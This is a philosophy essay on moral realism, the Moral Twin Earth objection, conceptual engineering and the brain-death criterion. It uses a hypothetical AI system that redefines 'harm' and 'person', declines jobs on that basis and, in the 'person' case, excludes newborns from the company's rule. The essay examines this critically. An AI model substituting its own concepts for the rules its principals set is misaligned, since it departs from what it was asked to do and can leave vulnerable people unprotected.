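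Boyd treats political history as evidence, rather like a series of experiments. He thinks people could see how deeply wrong slavery was only after they had learned something about human needs from the first democracies. Railton puts more weight on pressure from groups whose interests society discounts. Discounting them creates a potential for unrest, and when such a group can organise, it may force the society to change its norms. He doesn't claim that this always works. Plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years, and he expects progress to be slow wherever one group has much more power than another.

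Nicholas Sturgeon argued that the wrongness of slavery helps to explain why people turned against it. He was answering Gilbert Harman, who held that moral facts explain nothing. If you see children set fire to a cat and think "that's wrong", Harman says your psychology fully explains the thought. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) gives Sturgeon's answer, which is that the act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel. If it had not been wrong, the children would have been doing something else, such as petting the cat, and you would not have had the thought.

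Sturgeon applied the same reasoning to slavery. He held that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America, and that this helps explain why widespread moral opposition to slavery first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. In MIT OpenCourseWare's (2009) version, the American anti-slavery movement would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad. Boyd's theory needs explanations like this, because a property that had no effects could not regulate anyone's use of a word.

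A sceptic can accept that the cruelty of slavery caused opposition to it and still deny that any further moral fact did. Sturgeon replies that slavery's wrongness consists in its cruelty, just as water consists of H2O. This position is coherent, but the history of abolition alone can't establish it. That history also fits several moral theories that condemn slavery for different reasons, and Railton concedes that his account is too general to distinguish between close rivals.

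Boyd also makes a stronger claim, that almost all ordinary moral disagreements would disappear if people agreed about the nonmoral facts. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, criticises the popular idea that many false moral beliefs come from ignorance of such facts. Slavery seems to support Smyth, since many slaveholders saw every day what it did to people. Boyd and Railton can answer that self-interest and power kept slaveholders from learning from what they saw. This is believable, but it means better information may not be enough to correct a moral mistake. An AI system that studies user records gets plenty of information, but the users put no pressure on it unless they can object to its conclusions.

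### Objections from within the view

Boyd argues that moral words can refer to real kinds even though some moral questions seem to have no answer, because clusters should be expected to have unclear boundaries. When one species evolves into another, some populations fall in between, and a definition that assigned each of them to a species would draw lines that don't exist in nature. Realists could abuse this argument by declaring every unresolved dispute a borderline case. Boyd says many disputes are hard simply because the facts about society are complicated and people's interests distort their judgment. To show that a case is borderline, a realist should be able to say which parts of the cluster are present and which are missing. If the phone buyer's case turned out to be borderline, the AI system would do better to report those details than to adopt a sharper definition of harm.

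Two clusters regulating the same word would be a bigger problem. Boyd suggests that human nature might allow two stable ways of balancing the basic goods, each of which neglects something important. One community might favour close ties and the other independence. Each would raise its children to feel some needs more strongly than others, so its moral beliefs would help create the needs that make those beliefs true. Boyd would then say that "good" refers partly to each cluster, as in Hartry Field's theory of partial reference, and he concedes that moral realism as usually understood would be false. The claim that slavery is bad could still be true on both readings. The claim that the phone buyer has suffered harm might be true only for the community that prizes independence, and the system could not use it to correct the other community.

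Boyd adds that what each community is talking about still wouldn't depend on its opinions in the way his opponents claim. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) cites this point with approval. The point preserves a kind of objectivity, but it doesn't show how the two communities could settle a dispute with each other. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later based a well-known objection on a similar pair of communities.

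Another worry is that moral observation depends on moral theory. Someone who sees what is done to the cat and judges it wrong already believes that cruelty is wrong, so the observation is hardly independent evidence for that belief. Boyd answers that scientists also rely on theory to interpret their instruments, and that this works as long as the starting theory is roughly true. He thinks our early moral beliefs met that condition, because evolution and ordinary psychology make people fairly good at recognising their own and others' basic needs. In his view, this makes moral knowledge easier to explain than knowledge of chemistry, which began with a lucky guess about particles.

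This argument is convincing for hunger, injury and loneliness, but much less so for a contented person whose desires someone else has shaped, because evolution gave us no obvious way to notice that condition. An AI system could also start from a theory that was not even roughly true. For example, a system that assumed only planning matters would look for planning and overlook evidence that something else matters too.

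### Verdicts on the two examples

On Boyd's theory, the harm revision could well be a correction. This is easier to show than it was under the comparison with water, because the phone buyer's case only has to share a cluster of properties with injury and theft, not a single hidden nature. The system's records don't yet show that it does. If the case turned out to share only some of those properties, the system would be deciding a question that the concept of harm had left open.

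The revision of "person" does worse. Boyd doesn't define "person", but a cluster account might include self-awareness, planning, language, attachment to others and the capacity to suffer, which occur together because of human development and social life. The AI system keeps only self-aware planning. Newborns lack several of these properties, but they are going through the development that produces them, and Boyd allows such mechanisms to count towards membership. People with late dementia have lost some of the properties but often keep others. A cluster account might treat both groups as less typical persons, but it gives no reason to exclude them outright.

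The comparison with "water" suggested that the system had changed the subject. On Boyd's theory, the exclusion looks more like a misapplication, because two speakers can use different definitions and still refer to the same kind.

The system should not take newborns' silence as support for its definition either. Railton notes that children cannot organise to defend their interests, so any pressure on their behalf must come from people who care about them. The same is true of people with late dementia. Both groups also have needs, so on Boyd's account neglecting them would be bad even if the word "person" didn't apply to them.

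Apes, which may be borderline persons, are a harder case. Boyd's cluster consists of human needs, and his theory doesn't determine how much an ape's needs matter. A realist could add other animals' needs, but would have to show that the larger collection is still a cluster.

### How alien a true revision could be

The link to human needs limits how far a correct revision could depart from what people now believe. Railton says the value he describes is human value and exists only because humans do. A system could discover that some contented customers are worse off than they think, much as doctors discover illnesses in people who feel well. But if it concluded that friendship is harmful in itself, or that going blind harms nobody, it would almost certainly be mistaken or be describing something other than human value.

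The limit is not completely fixed, because Boyd later added that a cluster can change over time and remain the same cluster, as a species does when it evolves. Human needs could change too, and a company that shapes the desires of millions might help change them. But given Railton's distinction between wants and interests, a widespread wish for new phones would not by itself show that people had come to need them.

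Boyd's theory sets no such limit on what a system might want. He accepts that nonhuman minds could understand the facts about goodness and not care about them at all. Most people learn how others are doing partly through sympathy, which also moves them to help. A different kind of mind could work out the same facts from a theory of human psychology, as Boyd suspects some con artists do. An AI system that did this could be right about harm without wanting to prevent it.

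## From 1991: the Moral Twin Earth objection and the replies

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. The cannibals have a word for commending people, much as English speakers have "good". They apply it to bold people who collect a lot of scalps, while the missionary applies "good" to meek and gentle people. If each word only described the qualities its speakers commend, the missionary and the cannibals would have nothing to argue about, because each side could accept the other's description of the local warriors. Hare thought they obviously disagree. As Plunkett and Sundell (2013) recount, he concluded that the two words share a meaning, which lies in the attitude speakers use them to express.

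Hare wrote before Kripke, Putnam and Boyd. In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), Horgan and Timmons use reasoning like his against the moral realism of Boyd, Brink and Railton. The best-known version of their argument, which they first published in 1991, uses an imaginary planet they call Moral Twin Earth.

### Two planets that apply "right" differently

Moral Twin Earth has the same geography as Earth, and many people there speak a language that sounds just like English. They use "right" and "wrong" to judge actions, people and institutions. They are normally disposed to do what they call right, and they give it special weight when deciding what to do. But suppose that the property that causally regulates "right" on Earth is producing the most happiness overall, while on Moral Twin Earth it is following a rule that one could want everyone to follow. According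 to Geirsson (2014), in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, Horgan and Timmons attribute the difference partly to temperament, since Twin Earthlings may feel guilt more often and more intensely than we do, and feel less sympathy.

An explorer from Earth says that it would be right to kill one innocent person to save many. A Twin Earthling says that it would not be right. The argument against the causal theory then goes like this:

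1. On the causal theory, a moral word refers to the natural property that regulates its use in a community.
2. One property regulates "right" on Earth, and a different property regulates "right" on Moral Twin Earth.
3. So the two words refer to different properties, and what the explorer says can be true together with what the Twin Earthling says.
4. Two speakers disagree only if what they say cannot both be true.
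5. So, on the causal theory, the explorer and the Twin Earthling do not disagree.
6. But competent speakers judge that they do disagree, and this judgment is good evidence.
7. So the causal theory is false of moral words.

In Putnam's Twin Earth case, explorers who learn that the lakes contain XYZ report that "water" means something else on that planet, which ends any argument about whether the lakes contain water. Learning which property regulates "right" on each planet would not end the moral argument, because the two speakers would still have to decide whether to kill the innocent person.

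Horgan and Timmons call the causal theory chauvinistic, because it ties the meaning of a moral word too closely to the way one group happens to use it. They think the problem can also arise between people on Earth. Putnam once described a colleague, identified by Horgan and Timmons as Robert Nozick, who held that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible and that public schools were wrong too. Putnam thought Nozick had no good argument for treating the right to property as absolute. Both men had thought hard about the question, and it seems unlikely that more reflection would have led them to agree. If different properties regulated their moral words, then on the causal theory they meant different things by those words and were not really disagreeing.

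A realist could instead define moral words by truisms that almost everyone accepts, for example that one ought not to do what is wrong, or that right acts show equal concern and respect. Earthlings and Twin Earthlings would then mean the same thing by these words. Horgan and Timmons reply that the truisms fit many rival moral theories, so they don't determine which property each word refers to. If the same were true of "harm", an AI system that revised the concept would only be settling what the concept had left open.

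### An AI system in place of the twins

Suppose that setbacks to people's interests regulate how people use "harm". Because of training and several years of user records, a different property, loss of independence, regulates how the shopping app's AI system uses the word. In other respects the system uses it as people do. It turns down jobs because they would cause harm, warns people about harm, and criticises companies that cause it. A manager says that the app's scheme does not harm the contented phone buyer, and the system says that it does.

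On the causal theory, both statements can be true, because the manager and the system use the word for different properties. But they seem to disagree. Even if an engineer explained which property regulates each one's use of the word, they would still have to settle whether to extend the scheme.

The person example makes this result harder to accept. A nurse says a newborn is a person, and the system, whose use of "person" tracks self-aware planning, says it is not. If both statements are true, neither has anything to correct, although the newborn's protection depends on which one people listen to.

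Two differences from the original weaken the AI version. Twin Earthlings developed their moral vocabulary separately, but the system learned "harm" from what people wrote. If it still defers to people about the word, the same property may regulate both uses, so the example has to assume that training broke this connection. Twin Earthlings also feel guilt and resent people who act wrongly, while it is unclear whether a system that declines a job feels anything. This matters because the impression of disagreement depends heavily on the word playing the same role for both sides.

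The Twin Earth argument may not apply to "harm" as it does to "right". Sean Holland extended it to theories that define moral properties partly by people's responses to them, as some philosophers define colours. Gert (2006), in *Problems for moral twin earth arguments*, argues that the extension works only against theories that define moral value directly in this way. He thinks it fails against similar accounts of more basic notions such as "harm" and "benefit", which a theorist could then use to build an account of morality.

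### Whether Boyd's theory has this consequence

On Boyd's theory, "good" refers to goodness only if people's beliefs about goodness tend to become more accurate over time. Väyrynen argues that critics have overlooked this requirement, and that Boyd's theory doesn't conflict with intuition once we take it into account.

Väyrynen considers what would happen if people on both planets went on reasoning about morality without bias or flukes. If their uses of "good" would converge, the same property very likely regulates both uses, and the two groups have competing beliefs about one thing, which agrees with intuition. If their uses would not converge, then, assuming moral realism, people on at most one planet are on course to learn the truth about goodness. Something must explain why people on the other planet are not. The word might play a different role there, they might have started with too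 many false beliefs, or their methods of reasoning might be unreliable. Väyrynen thinks that once we add any of these details, the two words no longer clearly refer to the same property, as the objection requires them to.

He also notes that nobody on Putnam's Earth had encountered XYZ, whereas people on both moral planets regularly encounter both moral properties. Many acts that produce the most happiness also follow a rule that one could want everyone to follow. So people on the two planets would begin with many of the same moral judgments, which makes convergence more likely.

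I find the argument convincing if people on the two planets would converge, but less so if they wouldn't. Someone who reasons badly about what is right still seems to disagree with us about it. Horgan and Timmons also stipulate that people on both planets use the same reliable methods equally well. Väyrynen answers that people alike in all these respects would get about equally close to the truth about goodness. But this assumes there is one truth for both groups to approach, and Boyd himself allowed that two communities might settle on different clusters of goods.

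On Väyrynen's reading, how to judge the AI system's revision depends on whether the system and people would agree about harm after considering each other's evidence and arguments. The revision is a correction if they would agree that the scheme harms the phone buyer, and a misapplication if they would agree that it does not. Agreement that came only from the system's skill at persuasion would show neither. If they would never agree, the system may now mean something different by "harm".

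### How much the sense of disagreement proves

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that people sense that speakers on the two planets disagree, but denies that this is evidence about what "right" means. When Putnam asks whether XYZ is water, English speakers apply their own word to an imaginary case, whereas Horgan and Timmons ask them whether a word in an imaginary language means the same as an English word. Someone can use "elm" well without knowing what would make a word in another language a translation of it. Dowell sees no reason to think that "right" is different, since children learn moral words early, without the skills of a field linguist.

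Dowell compares theories of meaning to theories in biology. It would be surprising if non-experts could reliably tell whether two biological processes were of the same type, because that depends on which classification explains the most. A theory of meaning has to explain how people use language to communicate, coordinate and collect information, and people's impressions of an imaginary language may be a poor guide to that.

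Dowell suggests, for example, that a realist could adopt Ruth Millikan's theory of what words refer to. Roughly, a word refers to whatever it corresponded to on the occasions that explain why people kept using it. Millikan illustrates the idea with beavers, which slap the water with their tails to signal danger. Most slaps are false alarms, but a slap still means danger because taking cover helps the other beavers only when there is danger. This explanation does not depend on anyone's judgment about imaginary cases.

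On such a theory, we learn very little from the AI system's apparent disagreement with the manager. We would have to find out which property has kept people using "harm" and which has kept the system using it. If the properties are different, the system means something else by the word, however clear the disagreement seems. If they are the same, the revision is either a correction or a misapplication.

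Dowell's argument is strong against judgments about languages that nobody speaks. It does less to explain away the dispute between Putnam and Nozick, who both spoke English, because people in ordinary conversation notice when someone is contradicting them. The AI system also talks to people in English, although the question is whether its words mean what theirs do.

In 2013, Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk the sense of disagreement by explaining it in a way compatible with Boyd's theory. One such explanation might be that nearly everyone we meet who uses a word the way we use "right" is talking about the same thing as we are, so we expect the same of Twin Earthlings. Horgan and Timmons (2015), in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, reply that inference to the best explanation favours trusting the intuitions. An explanation based on what we're used to would also have to account for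 the difference between "right" and "water". People stop thinking that Twin Earthlings are talking about water once they hear about XYZ, but hearing what regulates "right" on each planet does not have the same effect.

Other critics advise realists to accept that people on the two planets do not disagree, even though intuition suggests they do. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) examines this advice. On this view, both of the AI system's revisions change the subject. In the harm example, the manager and the system might be able to accept this result by introducing a second word for loss of independence, but a second word for self-aware planners would not settle whether the rule protects newborns.

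### Disagreement without a shared subject

Plunkett and Sundell argue that people can disagree without sharing a meaning. Two people may use a word with different meanings and still disagree, because each is advocating a particular way of using it. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. In the whale trial, for example, Samuel Mitchill and the oil merchants could have meant different things by "fish" and still disagreed about which use the law should follow.

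If the dispute about the phone buyer is like this, the AI system has switched to a different concept of harm, but the manager cannot end the argument by pointing that out. They still disagree about which concept the company's rule ought to use. The system may have the better case, and if so, its revision would be an improvement but not a correction.

One objection is that Twin Earthlings would say they were arguing about killing an innocent person, not about a word. A defender can reply that people often don't notice when a dispute is about which concept to use. A more serious difficulty is that a different property might also regulate "should" on each planet. If so, the people of each planet could be correct, in their own sense of "should", about how people should use "right". Matti Eklund later developed a wider puzzle about such alternative normative concepts. In *A Second‐Order Moral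 Twin‐Earth*, Suarez uses a related thought experiment to test whether philosophers can treat some disputes in metaphysics as negotiations over concepts.

Geirsson explains the disagreement differently, by distinguishing what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to. Someone at a party can talk about "the man drinking a martini" and be understood, even if the man's glass contains water. Similarly, an explorer on Putnam's Twin Earth can use "water" to talk about the liquid in a lake there. The explorer and the locals might argue about how to manage the groundwater and find a solution. If they then learned that "water" refers to different liquids on the two planets, their disagreement would still have been genuine and the solution would still work.

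If the AI system uses "harm" to talk about whatever people mean by the word, then it really disagrees with them about that property. Its claim about the phone buyer is a correction if the property extends to his case, and a misapplication if it doesn't. But Geirsson's example is about how to manage a liquid that both sides can point to, not whether the liquid is water. Once the explorers know about XYZ, they have no reason to keep arguing about whether it is water. The explorer and the Twin Earthling would keep arguing about whether the killing was right, even after they fully understood how each used the word. Geirsson's distinction explains why people who don't know that their words differ can disagree, but it does not easily explain why they would continue once they do know.

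### Khoo and Knobe's experiments

Most of these arguments rely on what philosophers find intuitive. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe (2018) tested whether people who see a moral disagreement also think that at least one side must be wrong. They recruited participants online for three experiments.

In the first, 248 people read about Dylan, who tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. Sam says that Dylan didn't do anything morally wrong. Jim overhears this and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In some versions Sam comes from Jim's own culture, and in others a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial takes Sam's place. Each participant read one version and rated one statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The statement was either that at least one of the two judgments must be incorrect, or that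 it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No".

The second experiment, with 521 people, left out the word "No" and asked directly whether the two speakers disagree. The third, with 299 people, used only extraterrestrials. It compared the stabbing with a factual dispute, in which an extraterrestrial says that Napoleon always used to go into battle on a helicopter. The average ratings were:

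| Experiment | Jim's opponent and the topic | Jim may say "No" (1 and 3), or they disagree (2) | At least one must be incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same culture, stabbing | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 1 | Amazonian tribe, stabbing | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | Extraterrestrial, stabbing | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 2 | Same culture, stabbing | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | Amazonian tribe, stabbing | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | Extraterrestrial, stabbing | 5.8 | 4.2 |
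| 3 | Extraterrestrial, stabbing | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 3 | Extraterrestrial, Napoleon | 5.6 | 5.2 |

The gap between the two ratings was statistically significant only for the extraterrestrial in the first experiment, but for all three opponents in the larger second experiment. In the third, the gap was significant for the stabbing but not for Napoleon, so participants were not simply unwilling to call an extraterrestrial incorrect.

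Khoo and Knobe conclude that in some moral disagreements, neither side has to be wrong. They suggest that people disagree when they make conflicting proposals about what everyone in the conversation should accept. People can disagree without making incompatible claims. If one friend says "Let's get a coffee" and another says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, although neither has said anything true or false.

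The results count against the assumption that two speakers disagree only if what they say cannot both be true. They are weaker evidence that people think both sides can be right. Average ratings of 3.7 to 4.2 are close to the middle of the scale, so participants may have been divided or unsure. The gap appeared to grow as the opponent became more alien, but that trend was not statistically significant in the first two experiments. Participants heard nothing about which properties regulate the extraterrestrials' words, so these experiments do not test the Moral Twin Earth case.

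No participant in these studies judged a dispute with an AI system. If people react to AI systems as they did to extraterrestrials, many would say that the system disagrees with the manager about harm, and fewer would say that one of them must be incorrect. That result would be consistent with a change of subject but would not show that one had happened. It would also not be evidence about whether the scheme harms the phone buyer, because Khoo and Knobe stress that their argument concerns what moral words mean and does not assume that participants' judgments are true.

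### Theories on which both planets share a subject

Several philosophers accept that speakers on the two planets disagree and try to explain how their moral words could refer to the same property. One proposal uses reference magnetism, the idea that some properties are easier to refer to than others. On this view, "gold" refers to gold rather than to "gold, or anything found after the year 3000", partly because gold is the more natural grouping.

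Mark van Roojen answered the objection along these lines, and Dunaway and McPherson (2016) developed the approach further in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*. They want to explain why central normative words seem to keep their reference when their use varies, while many descriptive words do not. If one property near both planets' uses of "right" is a much stronger magnet than any other, both words refer to it, and speakers on at least one planet are applying the word wrongly. "Water" is different, because H2O and XYZ are about equally natural and each planet has only one of them.

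If there is such a magnet for "harm", and the AI system's use falls within its reach, the system has not changed the subject. Its revision is a correction if its classifications match the magnetic property better than people's do, and a misapplication if they match it worse. It is hard to find out which property is the magnet, since the system and the manager would each probably propose their own candidate. For readers who doubt that moral properties are special in this way, Dunaway and McPherson also offer an explanation of why normative words merely appear to keep their reference. On that alternative, the system could have changed the subject.

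Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, keeps Boyd's idea that something regulates our moral words, but replaces natural kinds with what he calls moral kinds, groupings that matter to the best moral theory whether or not they matter to science. He points out that we don't defer to scientists about what is good or just the way we defer to chemists about gold. We change our minds about what "just" applies to when we change our moral theory. Two communities could therefore respond to very different natural properties and still refer to the same moral kind.

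On this view, more user records alone could not show that the system's revision of "harm" is a correction. They might show that the app's users later lose money and friends, but moral theory would have to explain why shaping users' desires belongs in the same category as injury and theft. The revision is a correction if the best theory groups them together. If the theory separates them, and the same moral kind regulates the system's use of "harm" and ours, the revision is a misapplication.

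Ralph Wedgwood holds that a word's normative role determines what it refers to. Roughly, on his view, someone who judges one option to be better than another is committed to preferring it, and "better" refers to whatever relation makes this way of reasoning correct. Because the word plays the same role on both planets, it refers to the same relation on both, even if people on each planet apply it to different things.

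This gives a clear answer about the person example if the main role of "person" is to mark whom we owe protection. The system uses the word in that role when it decides whom the rule covers, so it is still talking about the same subject. If we owe newborns protection, as nearly everyone believes, the system misapplies the word when it excludes them. The comparison with "water" suggested that the system had changed the subject, because that comparison gave more weight to the samples from which people learned the word.

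"Harm" fits the approach less well, because calling something harmful does more than tell people to avoid it. Breaking a promise to a dead friend may be wrong, but many people would deny that it harms anyone. If the role of "harm" alone fixes what it refers to, the system's revision is a correction if people have the same kind of reason to avoid shaping desires as they have to avoid injuring someone, and a misapplication if they don't. If part of the meaning is descriptive, the system could keep the role and still use the word for something other than harm. More than one property might also make the same role appropriate, in which case the role alone would not fix the reference.

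### The expressivist conclusion

Unlike these realists, Horgan and Timmons doubt that any naturalist version of moral realism can succeed. They think philosophers should develop theories of moral language that do without the kind of moral facts realists believe in. Their own view is a form of expressivism, on which a moral word mainly expresses a stance that guides action rather than picking out a property. This easily explains why the explorer and the Twin Earthling disagree. The explorer is for killing one person to save many, the Twin Earthling is against it, and they cannot both get their way.

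The Moral Twin Earth argument does not establish expressivism by itself. Even if it refutes the causal theory, a realist could still accept that the planets disagree by appealing to reference magnets, moral kinds or normative role. Expressivists also have to explain why moral language behaves so much like factual language, a problem Sayre-McCord regards as the main difficulty for such views. For example, someone who says "If shaping desires is harmful, the rule forbids it" has not yet taken a stance on shaping desires, but "harmful" seems to mean what it always does.

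If expressivism is true of "harm", no one can show that the AI system is right by pointing to a property that the word has referred to all along. People can still call its revision a correction or an error, but in doing so they take a side in the moral dispute. An opponent of the app's scheme will say that the system has seen something the manager missed, and the manager will say that it has misapplied the word. They can still give each other reasons. For instance, the system may object because it believes that the phone buyer can no longer stop buying phones, and that belief could be false.

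Under expressivism, it also matters what the system's own words express. If the system has something like attitudes that guide what it does, it can disagree with the manager about harm as the two planets disagree about killing. If it only produces the sentences that a person with such attitudes would produce, it has not taken a side. It could still be useful in the argument, because the manager might read its sentences and come to oppose the scheme.

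## From 2000: changing a concept on purpose

Realists and expressivists disagree about what people are doing when they call something harmful, but both try to explain how people already use the word. Conceptual engineers ask whether people should keep using it that way. On their approach, an AI system could propose a new concept of a person without claiming to have discovered anything. People would then have to decide whether the new concept is better to use.

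### Carnap's replacements and Strawson's objection

Rudolf Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) contains the best-known early version of the idea. He called it explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that does some job better. One of his examples was "fish". Zoologists found that animals that live in water have little else in common, while cold-blooded vertebrates with lifelong gills share many properties, so they adopted a concept covering only that group, which Carnap labelled *piscis*. In his view, discoveries about animals gave the zoologists a reason to change the rules of their language. He denied that the change corrected anyone's factual beliefs.

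An explication should stay fairly close to the old concept, but Carnap was willing to give up some closeness for exactness and usefulness. How much to give up depends on the purpose. For example, logicians treat "if A, then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so "If the moon is made of cheese, then Paris is in France" counts as true. This is an odd account of ordinary English, but it makes proofs much simpler. Anil Gupta, whom Cappelen quotes in Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's collection *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), says that such a replacement can be a good meaning for a word in one context and a poor one in another.

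P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Even a clear and accurate textbook wouldn't tell him what he wanted to know. Frank Jackson has a similar worry about free will. Anyone can prove that people act freely by choosing a suitable meaning for "free", but the proof won't interest those who wanted to know whether they are free in the ordinary sense.

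Strawson's objection is especially serious for rules. A company that tells an AI system not to harm persons wants it to protect a certain group. If the system substitutes a clearer concept that covers a different group, it hasn't done what the company asked, even if the new concept is useful elsewhere.

### Haslanger: what do we want the concept to do?

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, points out that people can mean several things by a question like "What is gender?" They may want to know what our ordinary concept is, or which natural or social kind our words track. Haslanger mainly wants to know what the point of having the concept is, and which concept would serve it best. She thinks we can't learn what gender is from the world alone, because we have to decide what we need the concept for.

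Haslanger needed a concept of woman for fighting injustice. Roughly, she defined a woman as someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. On this definition being a woman is a social position, and feminists should hope that one day there will be no women. Haslanger knew that this clashed with ordinary usage, but she thought a theorist could keep the ordinary word if its central functions stayed the same, for example if it still helped to explain the main things people had used it to describe. She added a political condition, which depends on whether the theorist's goals are acceptable and on the effects of the change, including unintended ones.

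In her chapter for Burgess and colleagues, she concedes that her own definition wrongly excluded some women, because it depended on how other people see and treat a person, and other people prevent some women from presenting as women at all. The definition was meant to help women, but it left out some of the more vulnerable ones. The AI system's definition of "person" has a similar fault, since it leaves out newborns and people with late dementia.

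### Cappelen: the same topic with a different extension

In *Fixing Language* (2018), Cappelen answers Strawson by arguing that people can keep talking about the same topic while a word's extension changes. Suppose one speaker calls Jill smart compared with her classmates, and another calls her smart compared with everyone in town. Their claims differ slightly in content, but we would still report that both said Jill is smart. Cappelen thinks the same happens over time. "Family" may apply to more households now than it did a century ago, but people then and now have been talking about families.

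On this view, an AI system could use "person" for a new concept and still be discussing the same topic as everyone else. To judge whether a revision has changed the topic, Cappelen relies on whether we would report two speakers as having said the same thing. He offers no formula for how far a revision can go. Suppose the system and a nurse each say, "We must not harm persons." It might be fair to report that they agree in a discussion of great apes, but that report would be dangerously misleading on a maternity ward, because the system's rule doesn't cover the babies.

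One way to avoid the problem is to give each new concept a new word. David Chalmers suggests that philosophers who argue about freedom could label the neighbouring concepts "freedom₁", "freedom₂" and so on, and stop asking which of them is really freedom. Cappelen replies that the old word often matters, because it connects a discussion to earlier ones and affects people in ways that go beyond its meaning. Many same-sex couples, for example, would not have accepted all the rights of marriage under a newly invented name.

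Cappelen also thinks that changes of meaning are largely outside anyone's control. If externalists are right, reference depends partly on past events, which nobody can change, and on a pattern of use too complicated for anyone to grasp. He compares proposing a better concept to talking about crime in Baltimore, which hardly affects the crime there. Haslanger finds this too gloomy. She credits feminist writers with helping to change how people think about gender, and activists with helping to win recognition for adoptive and same-sex families. In 1968, a committee of thirteen people also helped to change who counts as dead. Cappelen and Haslanger could both be right, since a group can influence how a word is used without controlling what it ends up meaning.

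### The Harvard committee's new criterion of death

In the 1950s, hospitals began to use mechanical ventilators, which pump air into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe. Some patients with very severe brain injuries now had beating hearts but no sign of brain activity. In December 1967, Christiaan Barnard performed the first heart transplant. People wondered whether a heart donor was already dead or whether removing the heart killed the donor, as the physician and ethicist Robert Truog explains in Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky* (2018).

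Early the next year, Henry Beecher persuaded the dean of Harvard Medical School to set up a committee that included ten physicians, a lawyer and a theologian. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Beecher, Adams, Barger and colleagues, 1968) gave two reasons for wanting a new criterion of death. One was the burden of permanent unconsciousness on patients, their families, hospitals and people who needed the beds. The other was that obsolete criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplant.

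The committee proposed that doctors look for the following signs:

- The patient responds to nothing, not even intense pain.
- The patient does not move during at least an hour of observation, and makes no effort to breathe when doctors turn off the ventilator for three minutes.
- The patient has no reflexes in the eyes or throat, and as a rule none in the limbs. For example, the pupils stay wide in bright light.
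- A recording of the brain's electrical activity, where one is available, is flat.

Doctors were to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out low body temperature and drugs such as barbiturates, both of which can make the results misleading.

Patients who met these criteria would count as dead while their hearts were still beating, although they were alive under the law of the time. The committee cited a 1958 Arkansas case about Lucy Smith, who spent 17 days in a coma after the car accident that killed her husband. A petitioner argued that the couple had died at the same moment. The court refused to consider this, and held that someone who is breathing, though unconscious, is not dead. So the committee advised doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was legally "still alive". Unconscious patients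 who could breathe for themselves would still count as alive under the new criteria.

The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1981, added a new criterion for death to the old one. According to *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, a person is dead under the act if either their circulation and breathing or all functions of their entire brain have irreversibly stopped. Every US state has adopted some form of the act.

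### Did the committee find out what death is, or redraw it?

The committee wrote as if it were improving the way doctors detect death. It argued that the brain used to die within minutes of the heart stopping, so a stopped heart was an accurate enough sign. Ventilators could now keep a heart beating after the brain had died, which made the old sign unreliable. The committee also saw no need for a new statute, because courts already treated death as a question of fact for physicians. If the committee was only improving detection, the new criterion was a correction, like a better chemical test for gold.

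But the committee's stated reasons fit the other reading better. A shortage of beds or organs is a reason to want a new definition of death, but it isn't evidence that a particular patient is dead. Truog thinks the committee knew how to identify patients who would never wake up, but that nobody has convincingly shown that such patients are dead. He says that calling them dead because they have permanently lost consciousness is more a moral judgment than a biological fact.

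People grew uncomfortable with letting a moral judgment decide who was dead, and around 1981 the neurologist James Bernat offered a biological justification. He proposed that the brain integrates the body, so without it the body's functions break down and the heart stops within days. Truog thinks this prediction was probably accurate then, but intensive care has since made it false. Jahi McMath, a Californian girl, grew and went through puberty during the nearly five years that her family contested her diagnosis of brain death. She died of liver failure in June 2018. *Death pluralism* reports that the hormonal system and other integrated functions can continue in brain-dead patients, and that in 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics rejected the idea that the brain integrates the body. The council still kept brain death, with a new rationale.

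This history supports the view that people redrew the concept for a purpose. If the line had rested on Bernat's theory, the theory's failure should have seriously threatened it. Even Truog, who doesn't believe that brain death is biological death, still defends the line. Families use it to know when to begin mourning, and it allows organ donations that have saved or improved hundreds of thousands of lives. A supporter of the discovery reading can answer that scientists often reach a true conclusion before they find the right argument for it. That may be so here, but the right argument is still in dispute after several decades.

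The facts still limit where anyone can reasonably draw the line. Truog says that no correctly diagnosed patient has recovered any brain function. One neurologist thought McMath might have shown signs of consciousness. Others did not confirm this, but Truog accepts that doctors would have to refine their tests if such a case proved genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* distinguishes the tests from the standard they check for, such as the loss of all brain function. Whether a test detects that loss is a factual question, but it is much less clear that facts alone can show that the loss is death.

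Perhaps they can't, because dying takes time. *Defining Death Anew* describes death as a biological process with many intermediate stages, and calls its reduction to a single moment "an instrument of social functioning". *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* points out that people need such a moment because wills, marriages, insurance payments and a doctor's legal duties depend on it. This suggests that the committee settled a boundary that usage had left open, since earlier speakers had never met a patient whose heart kept beating after the brain had died. The Arkansas judges, however, thought existing usage was perfectly clear.

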